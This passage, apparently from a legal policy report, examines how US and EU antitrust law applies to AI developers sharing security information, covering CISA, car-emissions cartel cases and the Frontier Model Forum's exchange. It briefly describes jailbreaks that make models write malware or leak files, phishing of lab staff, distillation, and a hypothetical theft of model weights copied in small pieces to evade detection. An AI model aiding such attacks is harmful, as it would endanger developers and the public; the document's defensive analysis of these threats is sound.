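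AI developers could copy most of these safeguards, but two would suit them less well. A group limited to the largest developers could not promise open membership, which protected EPRI against complaints from excluded firms. Each utility also set its own level of acceptable risk, so one with weak security could read everything the program sent and change nothing. That freedom helped the program pass antitrust review, but it makes the letter a poor precedent for developers who want to require a minimum level of security from each other.

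### The reasoning of the 2014 statement

The letter covered only EPRI's program, and in 2014 some companies still hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. On April 10 of that year, the Justice Department and the FTC declared in a joint policy statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

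The agencies applied the rule of reason, looking at why companies share information, what they share and whether the exchange could harm competition. The purpose was good, since sharing makes networks safer and more efficient. The Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement* summarizes the agencies' view that cyber threat information is usually technical and limited in kind, which makes it very different from current or future prices, output or business plans. The cardboard box makers in the *Container* case could match a competitor's price once they knew it, but knowing the fingerprint of a malicious file doesn't help a company match prices.

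In October 2014 the Justice Department applied this reasoning to CyberPoint, a security company that planned a platform where businesses could report attacks anonymously, and again said it did not intend to sue.

The statement described how the FTC and DOJ would use their discretion but did not change the law. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) pointed out that it offered neither liability protection nor a safe harbor, the main things companies wanted from legislation.

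### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Lawyers often call it CISA, which is also the abbreviation for the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Act lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government to protect information systems and the information on them.

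Both kinds depend on the Act's definition of a "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code (2017) defines this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition excludes both speech that the First Amendment protects and conduct that "solely" breaks the terms of a consumer service or license. Congress later moved the definitions to another part of the U.S. Code but kept the consumer exclusion.

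A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify such things as:

- suspicious probing of a system
- a security flaw, or a way to exploit one or to defeat a security control
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the harm an incident caused, including what information the attacker took
- any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

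This is broader than the network addresses and file fingerprints that security teams usually mean by an indicator. The term "defensive measure" is broader still, covering any action, device, procedure or technique that is applied to a system to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or a flaw. A company's procedure for limiting access to its most valuable files would qualify. The Act does not protect hacking back, because it excludes measures that break into, destroy or substantially harm someone else's system without the owner's consent.

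The antitrust exemption is in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Under it, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also protects "assistance relating to the prevention, investigation, or mitigation" of a threat. This may be the most useful part for reducing weakest-link risk, because a developer without enough security staff needs help more than it needs more indicators. Unlike the 2014 statement, the exemption applies in private suits as well as government ones, and it covers state antitrust laws insofar as they are consistent with the federal ones.

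Under another provision that limits the exemption, the Act does not permit companies to fix prices, divide markets, monopolize, boycott, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive planning.

A separate provision bars lawsuits against a private company for monitoring systems or for sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures, if the company follows the Act's rules. Without it, a customer might sue a bank for breach of privacy over a threat report that raised no antitrust issue. To get this protection when sharing with the federal government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's approved channel. Other provisions exempt shared material from public disclosure laws.

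Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the indicator or by using software built for the job. For example, the company can leave an attacker's email address in a report but must remove an employee's medical details from the same message. It must also protect the indicators it holds against unauthorized access.

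Recipients must obey any lawful restrictions the sharer places on further use, which gives some legal weight to labels like those of the Traffic Light Protocol. But sharing information with one company does not entitle others to it, so large developers can exchange warnings under the Act and leave out a smaller one. EPRI's promise of open membership might have prevented that.

### Stolen weights, phishing, jailbreaks and distillation

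Congress wrote these definitions almost seven years before ChatGPT appeared, and the main way to tell how they apply to AI developers is to read the text.

The Act fits the theft of model weights well, because an intruder who copies them harms the confidentiality of information stored on the developer's system. The developer may tell its rivals which flaw the intruder used, what the intruder took and where the files went, and the rivals may lend engineers to investigate. Details of how the stolen model was trained would usually go beyond what is necessary to describe the threat. The Act fits less well when a thief works through people. An employee who accepts a bribe and copies the weights acts through an information system, but someone who offers an employee money at a conference has not yet touched one. A warning about such an offer might still qualify as describing an attempt on the weights,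 though a cautious lawyer would want some evidence of a plan to get into the systems.

A phishing campaign against lab staff is the clearest case. Suppose an attacker posing as a recruiter sends researchers at several labs a job description containing malware. The 2015 law's definition of a cyber threat indicator expressly includes methods of getting a legitimate user to help an attacker unwittingly. The first lab to notice can send the others the attacker's address, the message's wording and the file's fingerprint, after removing unrelated personal details about the researcher who received it.

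The answer is less certain for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. If the jailbreak makes an AI agent reveal another customer's files or run an attacker's code, it defeats a security control, and the Act covers information about it. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot explain how to produce a poison bypasses a rule meant to protect people outside the system, and may leave the system's own confidentiality and availability intact. A developer could argue that it still harms the system's integrity, because the model no longer behaves as its owner intended. An opponent would reply that the user only violated a consumer service's terms, and that the Act excludes such violations. The opponent probably has the better argument when someone uses an ordinary consumer account and does nothing else unauthorized. If the same person asks for malware and uses it against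 a hospital, the attack is a cybersecurity threat, and developers may share information about it.

For a similar reason, it is doubtful whether mass querying for adversarial distillation meets the definition of a threat. The copier obtains only answers that the developer also sells to everybody else, not the weights, so it is hard to say which information has lost its confidentiality. The developer has a stronger case if the copier uses stolen credentials or gets around technical controls that keep unauthorized users out. Such conduct also falls outside the exclusion for "solely" breaking a consumer term, and many copiers would be using business accounts, whose terms are not consumer terms. But conduct outside the exclusion must still meet the definition of a threat.

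Specialists disagree about whether the Act covers AI risks. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should add definitions for things like distillation attacks. Just Security, whose writers contributed to a 2026 bill modeled on the Act, argues that the Act does not cover the current AI risks. That claim is too broad for stolen weights and phishing, but it is a reasonable warning about jailbreaks and distillation, where a company would be relying on an untested reading of the Act.

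Even a favorable reading of the Act would protect only part of a joint response to distillation. An agreement to ban the same accounts could be a boycott, which the Act does not protect. A long list of suspicious accounts might also count as a customer list, although a few account patterns tied to a specific campaign look much more like indicators. Feeding suspected copiers false answers to spoil their models would also be a problem, because a defensive measure must not substantially harm information on someone else's system.

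Other kinds of cooperation clearly fall outside the 2015 law's protection. Developers who jointly delay releases are not exchanging cyber threat indicators, and it is hard to describe the delay as assistance against a cybersecurity threat. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the results concern a danger to people and need not involve an attack on a computer.

### What the law produced

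The Act's most visible product is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free feed run by the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. The government's server then sends indicators in real time, and participants can send back their own. Most of the indicators come from government agencies.

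Companies used the feed mainly to receive information, not to share it. Nextgov reported in June 2018 that only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing. In September 2024, the department's inspector general found that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93%. Officials attributed much of that drop to a single federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving its data into the system. Since so much of the volume had come from one agency, the feed had never pooled much information from industry.

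These figures are a poor measure of the antitrust exemption, though, because it also covers companies that share directly with each other or through an ISAC, and those companies do not have to report what they share to anyone. The Act may have helped these companies by settling arguments with their own lawyers. Just Security makes roughly this argument, saying that the Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed but dramatically improved clarity. Many of the Act's critics in 2015 worried about privacy, but the Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the law.

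The Act's temporary lapses were a rough test of how much it mattered. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without it, the private exchange of threat information and the market for security services "may collapse". Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting or expanding it. His impression comes from running an established alliance whose members already had contracts and habits of sharing. The lapses were also short, and companies had reason to expect a renewal, so this is weak evidence about AI developers, who would have to set up new exchanges and persuade their lawyers from the beginning.

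### Two lapses and a deadline in December 2026

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has since extended it for short periods through provisions attached to government funding laws. The Act has lapsed twice, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
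| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed for three days |
| February 3 to December 11, 2026 | In force under further extensions |

On December 5, 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire on December 11, the same day as the law funding the government. Trapnell (2026) reported on November 30, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that Congress had not yet replaced the funding law. Senators expected another temporary measure lasting into February or March. Earlier temporary measures also extended the Act, so the next one may too.

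The main obstacle to a long renewal is a demand from Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, that has little to do with antitrust. He insists on adding a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has sponsored a ten-year extension without changes and also proposed a version that would retroactively protect sharing during the first lapse. The standoff has lasted more than a year, and thirty-five industry groups have asked negotiators to keep a House provision in the annual defense bill that would renew the Act through 2035 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). A draft AI bill from June 2026 would also extend the Act through fiscal 2035 (Mollenkamp, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

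An unchanged extension would not resolve the doubts about jailbreaks and distillation. Daniel favors a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to write new definitions. On November 20 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

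### The withdrawn guidelines and their replacement

While the Act was approaching its first expiration, the antitrust agencies were withdrawing older guidance that companies had used to plan their cooperation. In February 2023 the Justice Department withdrew three statements about health care, and the FTC followed in July. Although Congress had nothing to do with these statements and they concerned hospitals and doctors, lawyers in many industries relied on one part of them. It set out a "safety zone" for exchanging data on prices and costs, which the agencies would not normally challenge if:

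- a third party collected the data
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five companies contributed to each statistic
- no company accounted for more than 25% of it
- nobody could identify an individual company's figures.

The Justice Department considered the statements outdated and too permissive about information sharing. Companies can now use software to infer a lot about a competitor from data that once seemed safe to share because it was old or anonymous.

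Losing the safety zone made almost no difference to developers sharing attack warnings, because it dealt with prices and costs, and a three-month-old warning is nearly useless. The safety zone would have mattered more for a survey of what each developer spends on security, from which a weak company could learn how far behind it was. Even then, the survey might not have qualified, because one or two large developers could have accounted for more than 25% of the total.

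In December 2024 both agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, the FTC by three votes to two. The majority thought the guidelines no longer reflected current law or technology. The dissenters objected to removing them without a replacement, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chairman the following month. The guidelines also had a safety zone for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The leading AI developers would have been far above that limit, but they did lose a public explanation of how the agencies would weigh a joint project's benefits against its risks.

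Neither withdrawal included the 2014 statement on cyber threats, but both removed guidance it was based on. According to a 2014 analysis in the National Law Review, the statement's principles came from the 2000 guidelines and the 1996 health care statements. The core reasoning about technical data doesn't depend on those documents, but a lawyer asked about a less familiar arrangement, such as a shared team of testers, now has less to cite than in 2014.

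When the agencies asked for comments on replacement collaboration guidelines, groups including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute urged them to address cooperation on AI security, according to Just Security. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, but by that summer the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. They could include it in the new guidelines or publish it separately, as they did for cyber threats in 2014.

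## The car-emissions cases, where technical cooperation became collusion

The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act concern warnings about attacks, and neither covers an agreement between developers on how well each will protect its own systems. The closest precedents for such an agreement come from the car industry. In the United States and Europe, competing carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust, and antitrust authorities later accused them of using the cooperation to hold the technology back.

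### The American carmakers' joint program

Exhaust fumes caused about 60% of American air pollution in the late 1960s, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and the federal government encouraged carmakers to develop control equipment together. The carmakers had been sharing patents on such equipment since July 1955. Sharing spreads a good invention quickly, but a company then gains little by inventing one first.

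In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. The department's main example was a General Motors device that fed unburned gases back into the engine and cost buyers only $5 to $10. All the companies installed it starting with the 1963 models, but the department alleged that they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also alleged that they had falsely called further controls "technologically impossible" for all 1966 models, and relented only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

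The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government wanted.

No court decided who was right. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the parties then negotiated a consent decree, a court order that defendants accept without admitting liability. Los Angeles County, New York and others tried to block it or add an admission, which would have helped them sue for triple damages. The judge explained in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* that the defendants refused to settle on those terms, and he approved the decree in October 1969. Private suits did not resolve the question either. At one stage of *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, in 1973, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The government's case is therefore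 better evidence of what it will sue over than of what the carmakers did.

Besides prohibiting delays, the decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The court relaxed these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which expressly allowed lawful joint research. The companies still could not agree to delay installing a device or to refrain from filing individual statements with a regulator. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about their research.

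AI developers could face the same two problems as the carmakers. One part of the government encouraged the carmakers to cooperate, but another part still sued them. The remedy then restricted useful cooperation, as well as the alleged collusion, for a decade or more.

### What BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen agreed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Carmakers can remove up to about 90% of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, as the law firm Portolano Cavallo explains in *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. A carmaker that made room for a bigger tank could offer a cleaner car, or one that needed fewer refills.

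From June 2009 to October 2014, the three German groups coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption, according to the European Commission's letter to them in *Case AT.40178* (2021). Anyone who knows a car's tank size, range and consumption can estimate how thoroughly it will clean its exhaust. Each company could therefore be fairly sure that the others would not do much better than the law required.

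EUbusiness's *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reports that the Commission used the term "over-fulfilment" for doing better than the legal standard. The Commission found that all the companies had the technology to do so. The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests, and the Commission made no finding that the companies had colluded on that software.

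The fines came to €875 million. Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Sparing the company that reveals a cartel gives every member of a legally doubtful arrangement a reason to report the others first, and AI developers that already distrust each other would have to take this into account.

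### Article 101 and restrictions "by object"

The Commission acted under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Article 101 prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. Even an informal understanding counts as an agreement. The article also applies to American companies whose agreements affect the EU, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

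If the Commission relies on an agreement's effect, it has to show what the agreement did, or would probably do, to the market. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is so harmful by nature that this analysis is unnecessary. Price-fixing is the standard example, as it is for the American per se rule.

The Commission found that the carmakers had limited innovation and customers' choice by agreeing not to compete on how well their cars cleaned exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Article 101(1)(b) prohibits agreements that limit technical development, but no earlier cartel case had rested on that ground alone, so the Commission cut the fines by 20%.

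BMW objected that it had always built its tanks well above the agreed sizes and had put two tanks in most of its diesel cars. The Commission recognized this in its decision, according to the BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*. This was no defense, because an agreement that restricts competition by object is illegal even if nobody carries it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains. All three groups settled instead of contesting the new theory in court.

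### What the Commission accepted

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department told the companies which parts of their cooperation it saw no reason to investigate further.

| Cooperation | Reason for accepting it |
|---|---|
| Joint software for dosing AdBlue | Each company programmed it separately for its own models |
| Focusing joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
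| A standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved money |
| Minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one product for all the cars |
| Refill warnings for drivers | Customers did not seem to choose a car by its warnings |
| Planning a supply network | Companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
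| A common position on proposed laws | It served only to influence legislation, not conduct in the market |

Several of these reasons depend on what each company was still free to do on its own. The carmakers could share the software and parts standards, and even choose the technology together, as long as each still decided how clean its own cars would be.

The letter gave the department's views and was not a formal Commission decision. Companies with a new legal question can also ask the Commission for informal guidance before they start, under a notice it revised in 2022. The Commission can decline to answer, and its guidance, like an American business review letter, does not bind the courts. Still, the procedure exists for unfamiliar cases such as a security arrangement between AI developers.

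### The exemption in Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful in the EU if the companies prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

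This gives safety more weight than American courts do after *Professional Engineers*. In 1994 the Commission exempted a joint venture for a new type of car glass partly because the glass would make driving safer. Hua and Belfield (2021) give this example in *AI & Antitrust*, a law journal article unrelated to the Chamber of Commerce's paper of the same name. However, they warn that companies can rarely use the exemption for a restriction by object.

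The second condition is also hard for the weakest-link argument to meet, since much of the benefit of preventing a model theft goes to people who never bought the model. Hua and Belfield expect companies to have trouble proving that keeping research from malicious users helps consumers enough to outweigh the lost competition. The benefit of a cleaner car or a longer-lasting fire alarm to its buyer is easier to measure.

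### The 2023 guidelines and the UK

The Commission explains how it applies these rules in its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which replaced a 2011 version. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023), the Commission rewrote the chapter on information exchange to reflect newer court rulings and its own decisions, and added advice on which exchanges restrict competition by object. Another firm, VBB (2023), noted that the chapter also covers unilateral announcements. A developer that publicly signals how little it will spend on security if its rivals do the same could therefore have an antitrust problem without ever meeting them.

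Under the 2011 version, an exchange was riskier if it covered much of the market and the information was confidential, recent and specific to one company. A useful attack warning has most of these features, but it reveals little about a rival's commercial strategy. Plans for future security features would reveal more.

The Commission also adopted two block exemptions, which are safe harbors for whole categories of agreement. They cover certain research and specialization agreements until June 2035, but not information exchange as such. A joint project to develop better protection for model weights might qualify if it met the conditions, which include limits on market share. An information-sharing center would have to rely on the guidelines and its own lawyers' advice.

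The UK's Chapter I prohibition is very similar in substance to Article 101(1). Since Brexit, British courts and the Competition and Markets Authority have had to avoid inconsistency only with EU case law from before the UK left the EU's legal system, so they may follow the 2021 car decision but do not have to. An agreement between large AI developers would probably affect both markets, so it would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

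### Hua and Belfield on cooperation between AI companies

Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined 14 forms of AI cooperation under EU law. They concluded that competition law should not be "an insurmountable obstacle", because precautions that are fairly easy to take would deal with most of the risk. Six of the 14 relate to security.

| Form of cooperation | Main legal risk | Suggested precaution |
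|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents | A recent incident may reveal a company's research | Publish it, or combine reports through a third party |
| Simulated attacks on each other | Testers and targets may exchange technical secrets | Use a clean team or outside testers |
| Monitoring or auditing each other | The auditor may learn a rival's plans and technology | Use an independent outsider |
| Common standards | The standard may shut out competitors | Open the process and keep the standard voluntary where possible |
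| Warning rivals before a release | The warning may lead to an agreed delay | Give rivals no power to delay the release |
| Rules that forbid some releases | They may limit output by object | Use voluntary guidance or limited release |

Mutual audits would have trouble meeting the third condition of the exemption. If an outsider can do the inspection, letting a rival do it is not indispensable. Hua and Belfield allow for cases in which only competitors have the necessary skill, but they want strict limits on how inspectors use what they learn. An outside inspector also has to keep each company's secrets from the others. A Swiss consultancy, AC-Treuhand, broke EU competition law by helping to run a chemicals cartel, even though it sold no chemicals.

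The article appeared in spring 2021, a few months before the car decision. Its warnings about restrictions by object dealt mainly with companies that stop or delay releases. The car decision extended that concern to products that companies release with one feature kept below what they could achieve. The guidelines the article relied on have since changed. The EU's AI Act, which was only a proposal when the article appeared, became law in 2024 and requires the makers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against theft and attack. Developers could now collude not to exceed that legal minimum, as the carmakers did with theirs. They would be unlikely to get much sympathy, since the EU's competition chief argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI.

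### A minimum level of security and a maximum one

According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The car cases partly answer that question for security standards.

Suppose six developers agree that nobody may copy model weights without a second employee's approval. Each may add stricter controls, any other developer may join, and an outside auditor checks that they all comply. This agreement closely resembles the minimum requirements for car parts that the Commission accepted. It also helps with weakest-link risk, because only the developers below the minimum have to change anything.

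Now suppose the six agree that a second person's approval is enough, that none of them will go further before 2028, and that none will advertise better protection than the others. This resembles the agreement on AdBlue tanks, and the 2028 date resembles the delay alleged in 1969. The agreement does not improve the weakest developer's security, and it removes the commercial reason for the others to improve theirs. It also protects the weakest developer from losing customers to a safer rival.

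The advertising ban would be unlawful for much the same reason as the limit itself. In April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association about €458 million for a recycling cartel that included an agreement not to advertise how recyclable their cars were. The British competition authority fined carmakers over similar conduct on the same day. Developers might reply that boasting about security attracts attackers, which is a good reason for each of them to keep technical details secret but hardly justifies an agreement that stops a company from telling customers it has passed a harder test.

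Business customers ask how well a supplier protects itself, so developers cannot easily argue that security is like the refill warnings, which customers seemed to ignore. In either legal system, this customer interest would count against an agreement to limit security.

Agreeing on a minimum also carries risk. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to reduce emissions from the cars they sold nationwide, while federal officials were preparing to loosen the rules. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which ended quietly some months later, according to Law360's *How Companies Can Conspire To Save The Planet*. A minimum can also turn into a maximum if members tell each other how far above it they plan to go, since each then knows how little it needs to do to keep up. The auditor in the first example could prevent this by reporting only whether each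 developer meets the minimum.

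## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Six American AI companies have had an agreement to warn each other about security dangers since March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they fund, runs the exchange. Unlike the carmakers' understandings, the agreement sets no minimum or maximum level of performance for members. Each company decides what to send and how to respond to the warnings it receives.

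### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page. The Forum works on good practice and standards, supports research, and shares safety and security information among its members. It focuses on severe dangers to the public, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

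The Frontier Model Forum is a small organization. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Each member has one seat on the board, and most board members work on policy rather than network defense. The budget also pays for work on biological risks and safety testing, so it probably leaves little for analysts to check and combine reports as a large ISAC's staff would.

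The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page set these conditions for joining in 2025:

- the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale
- a public acknowledgment that such models carry risks, with published guidelines for evaluating and reducing them
- internal safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release
- support for AI safety research, including evaluations by outsiders
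- a commitment to take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

These conditions discourage companies from joining for the reputation without contributing anything. But they also exclude developers with strong models and poor safety procedures, and those developers may be the easiest to attack.

Just Security listed the same six members in the summer of 2026. In November, officials from five of them endorsed a new jailbreak rating scale in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Nobody from Meta did, but that alone does not suggest Meta had left. As far as the public record shows, all six were still members in early December 2026.

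### What members can share

At first the Forum mostly passed on what members had already published. When Anthropic described new jailbreaks or OpenAI released a threat report, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections for confidential sharing, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The resulting agreement is voluntary and open only to members, and it covers three categories of information.

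| Category | What it covers | Example | Protection under the 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | A jailbreak that makes a model write malware | Uncertain for many jailbreaks |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it | The address of a server that an intruder used to reach model weights | Strong |
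| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Test results showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon | Weak or absent |

The last category has no real equivalent in banking, where a sharing center deals with attacks on banks, not with what their products can do. It is also the most commercially revealing. A developer that warns its rivals about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also tells them how good its next product will be. The rivals also learn that the ability is achievable, which may help them decide what to work on.

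The agreement restricts how recipients may use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety and security. A company that receives a jailbreak may train its own model to resist it, build a test from it, or check its systems for the same weakness. It may not use the information to make its model more attractive to customers.

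This rule is hard to enforce because an engineer who has read about a rival's unreleased model cannot forget it when planning the next product. A company could keep the reports within a clean team, but that team would still have to tell the engineers who build the model what to fix.

### Results from the first year

Members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. A developer can test its own model against a rival's jailbreaks to find out which ones work. The Forum also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

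In May the Frontier Model Forum reported that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It has not published the figures an outsider would need to judge this, such as how many reports members sent, how many came from each company, or how long a warning took to reach the others. It also has not shown whether any member became harder to attack.

Some secrecy is justified, because describing a repaired flaw might help an attacker find the same flaw elsewhere. But publishing the total number of reports and the typical delay would tell an attacker very little. The public knows how few companies contributed to the government's indicator feed partly because an inspector general investigated it. No inspector general oversees the Forum, so its members would have to choose to publish such figures.

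The February update also announced a plan to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. In May the Forum said it was still working on this but named no candidates. Its list of publications in September included no later report on information sharing.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief distinguishes information sharing from two other activities that people often confuse with it.

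| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | A company informs an authority | Mainly the affected company's own teams |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

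The difference between sharing and reporting matters especially for failed attacks. A failed attempt to steal weights may not be serious enough to require a report, yet it is the warning a less protected developer needs most. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary sharing suits such near misses better, and warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in keeping those duties narrow, but the concern is reasonable, since a company that expects an official investigation will hesitate to describe a near miss to anyone.

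The arrangement has a gap in incident response. The brief says that a company under attack may bring in outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government agencies, but does not mention other developers. The 2015 Act would let a well-staffed member lend engineers to a weaker one, but nothing the Forum has published suggests that members have agreed to do this.

### A hypothetical intrusion

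Suppose an intruder steals the password of a contractor at Developer A, a Forum member. The intruder logs in, exploits a flaw in the software that assigns work to A's computers, and reaches a server holding the weights of an unreleased model. The intruder begins copying the weights to rented servers abroad, in pieces small enough to look like ordinary traffic. A's security team notices and cuts the connection before much has been copied.

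In the first hours after an intrusion, a member's incident response team isolates the affected machines, changes passwords and works out what the intruder took. It can then decide what to tell the other members.

| Detail | Use to the other members | What it could reveal | What A could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of the rented servers | They can block them and search old records | Almost nothing | Send immediately |
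| The software flaw | They can repair it or switch off the affected feature | Which software A uses | Send, and tell the software's maker |
| The pattern of small transfers | They can look for the same pattern | How A's monitoring works | Describe the pattern but not A's alarm settings |
| How the intruder got the password | They can warn their own contractors | The contractor's identity | Leave out the name |
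| Size of the weight files | Very little | Size of A's next model | Leave out |
| Number of machines in the cluster | Very little | A's computing capacity | Leave out |
| Planned release date | None | A's commercial plans | Leave out |

Sharing a model's file size can reveal commercially sensitive information. If a model uses two bytes for each parameter, a rival that learns its file is 4 terabytes can infer that it has about 2 trillion parameters. But the details most useful for defense are mostly different from the most commercially sensitive ones, so a developer could send a good warning without revealing much.

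A's lawyers would probably still want to read the warning first. They would remove anything about capacity or release plans, along with personal information about the contractor, which the 2015 Act requires A to remove if it is unrelated to the threat. They would also consider lawsuits over the intrusion itself. The Act bars suits over properly sharing the warning, but customers whose data the intruder saw could still sue A for poor security. If A admits in the warning that it had known about the software flaw for months, those customers might use the admission as evidence.

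Suppose Developer B receives the warning, searches its records and finds that one of the servers contacted B's login page for contractors two days earlier. B can close that route before the intruder returns and send A another address to investigate, so the exchange helps both companies.

The lawyers would have to get involved again if the two security teams started planning a joint response. An agreement between A and B to stop using the contractor's employer could be a group boycott, and an agreement to postpone their next models until both had repaired the flaw could be an output restriction. Each company may do either of these things on its own.

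Delay would make some of the warning useless. An intruder can rent new servers within hours, so a list of addresses that spends four days in legal review may protect nobody. Information about the flaw, though, stays useful until everyone has fixed it. Members could save time by agreeing on a standard form for the safest details, which security staff could then send without asking a lawyer each time. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers the industry would need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new AI threats.

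### Cautious company lawyers

According to Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, argued in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbor, the risk-averse legal teams at leading AI companies were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees".

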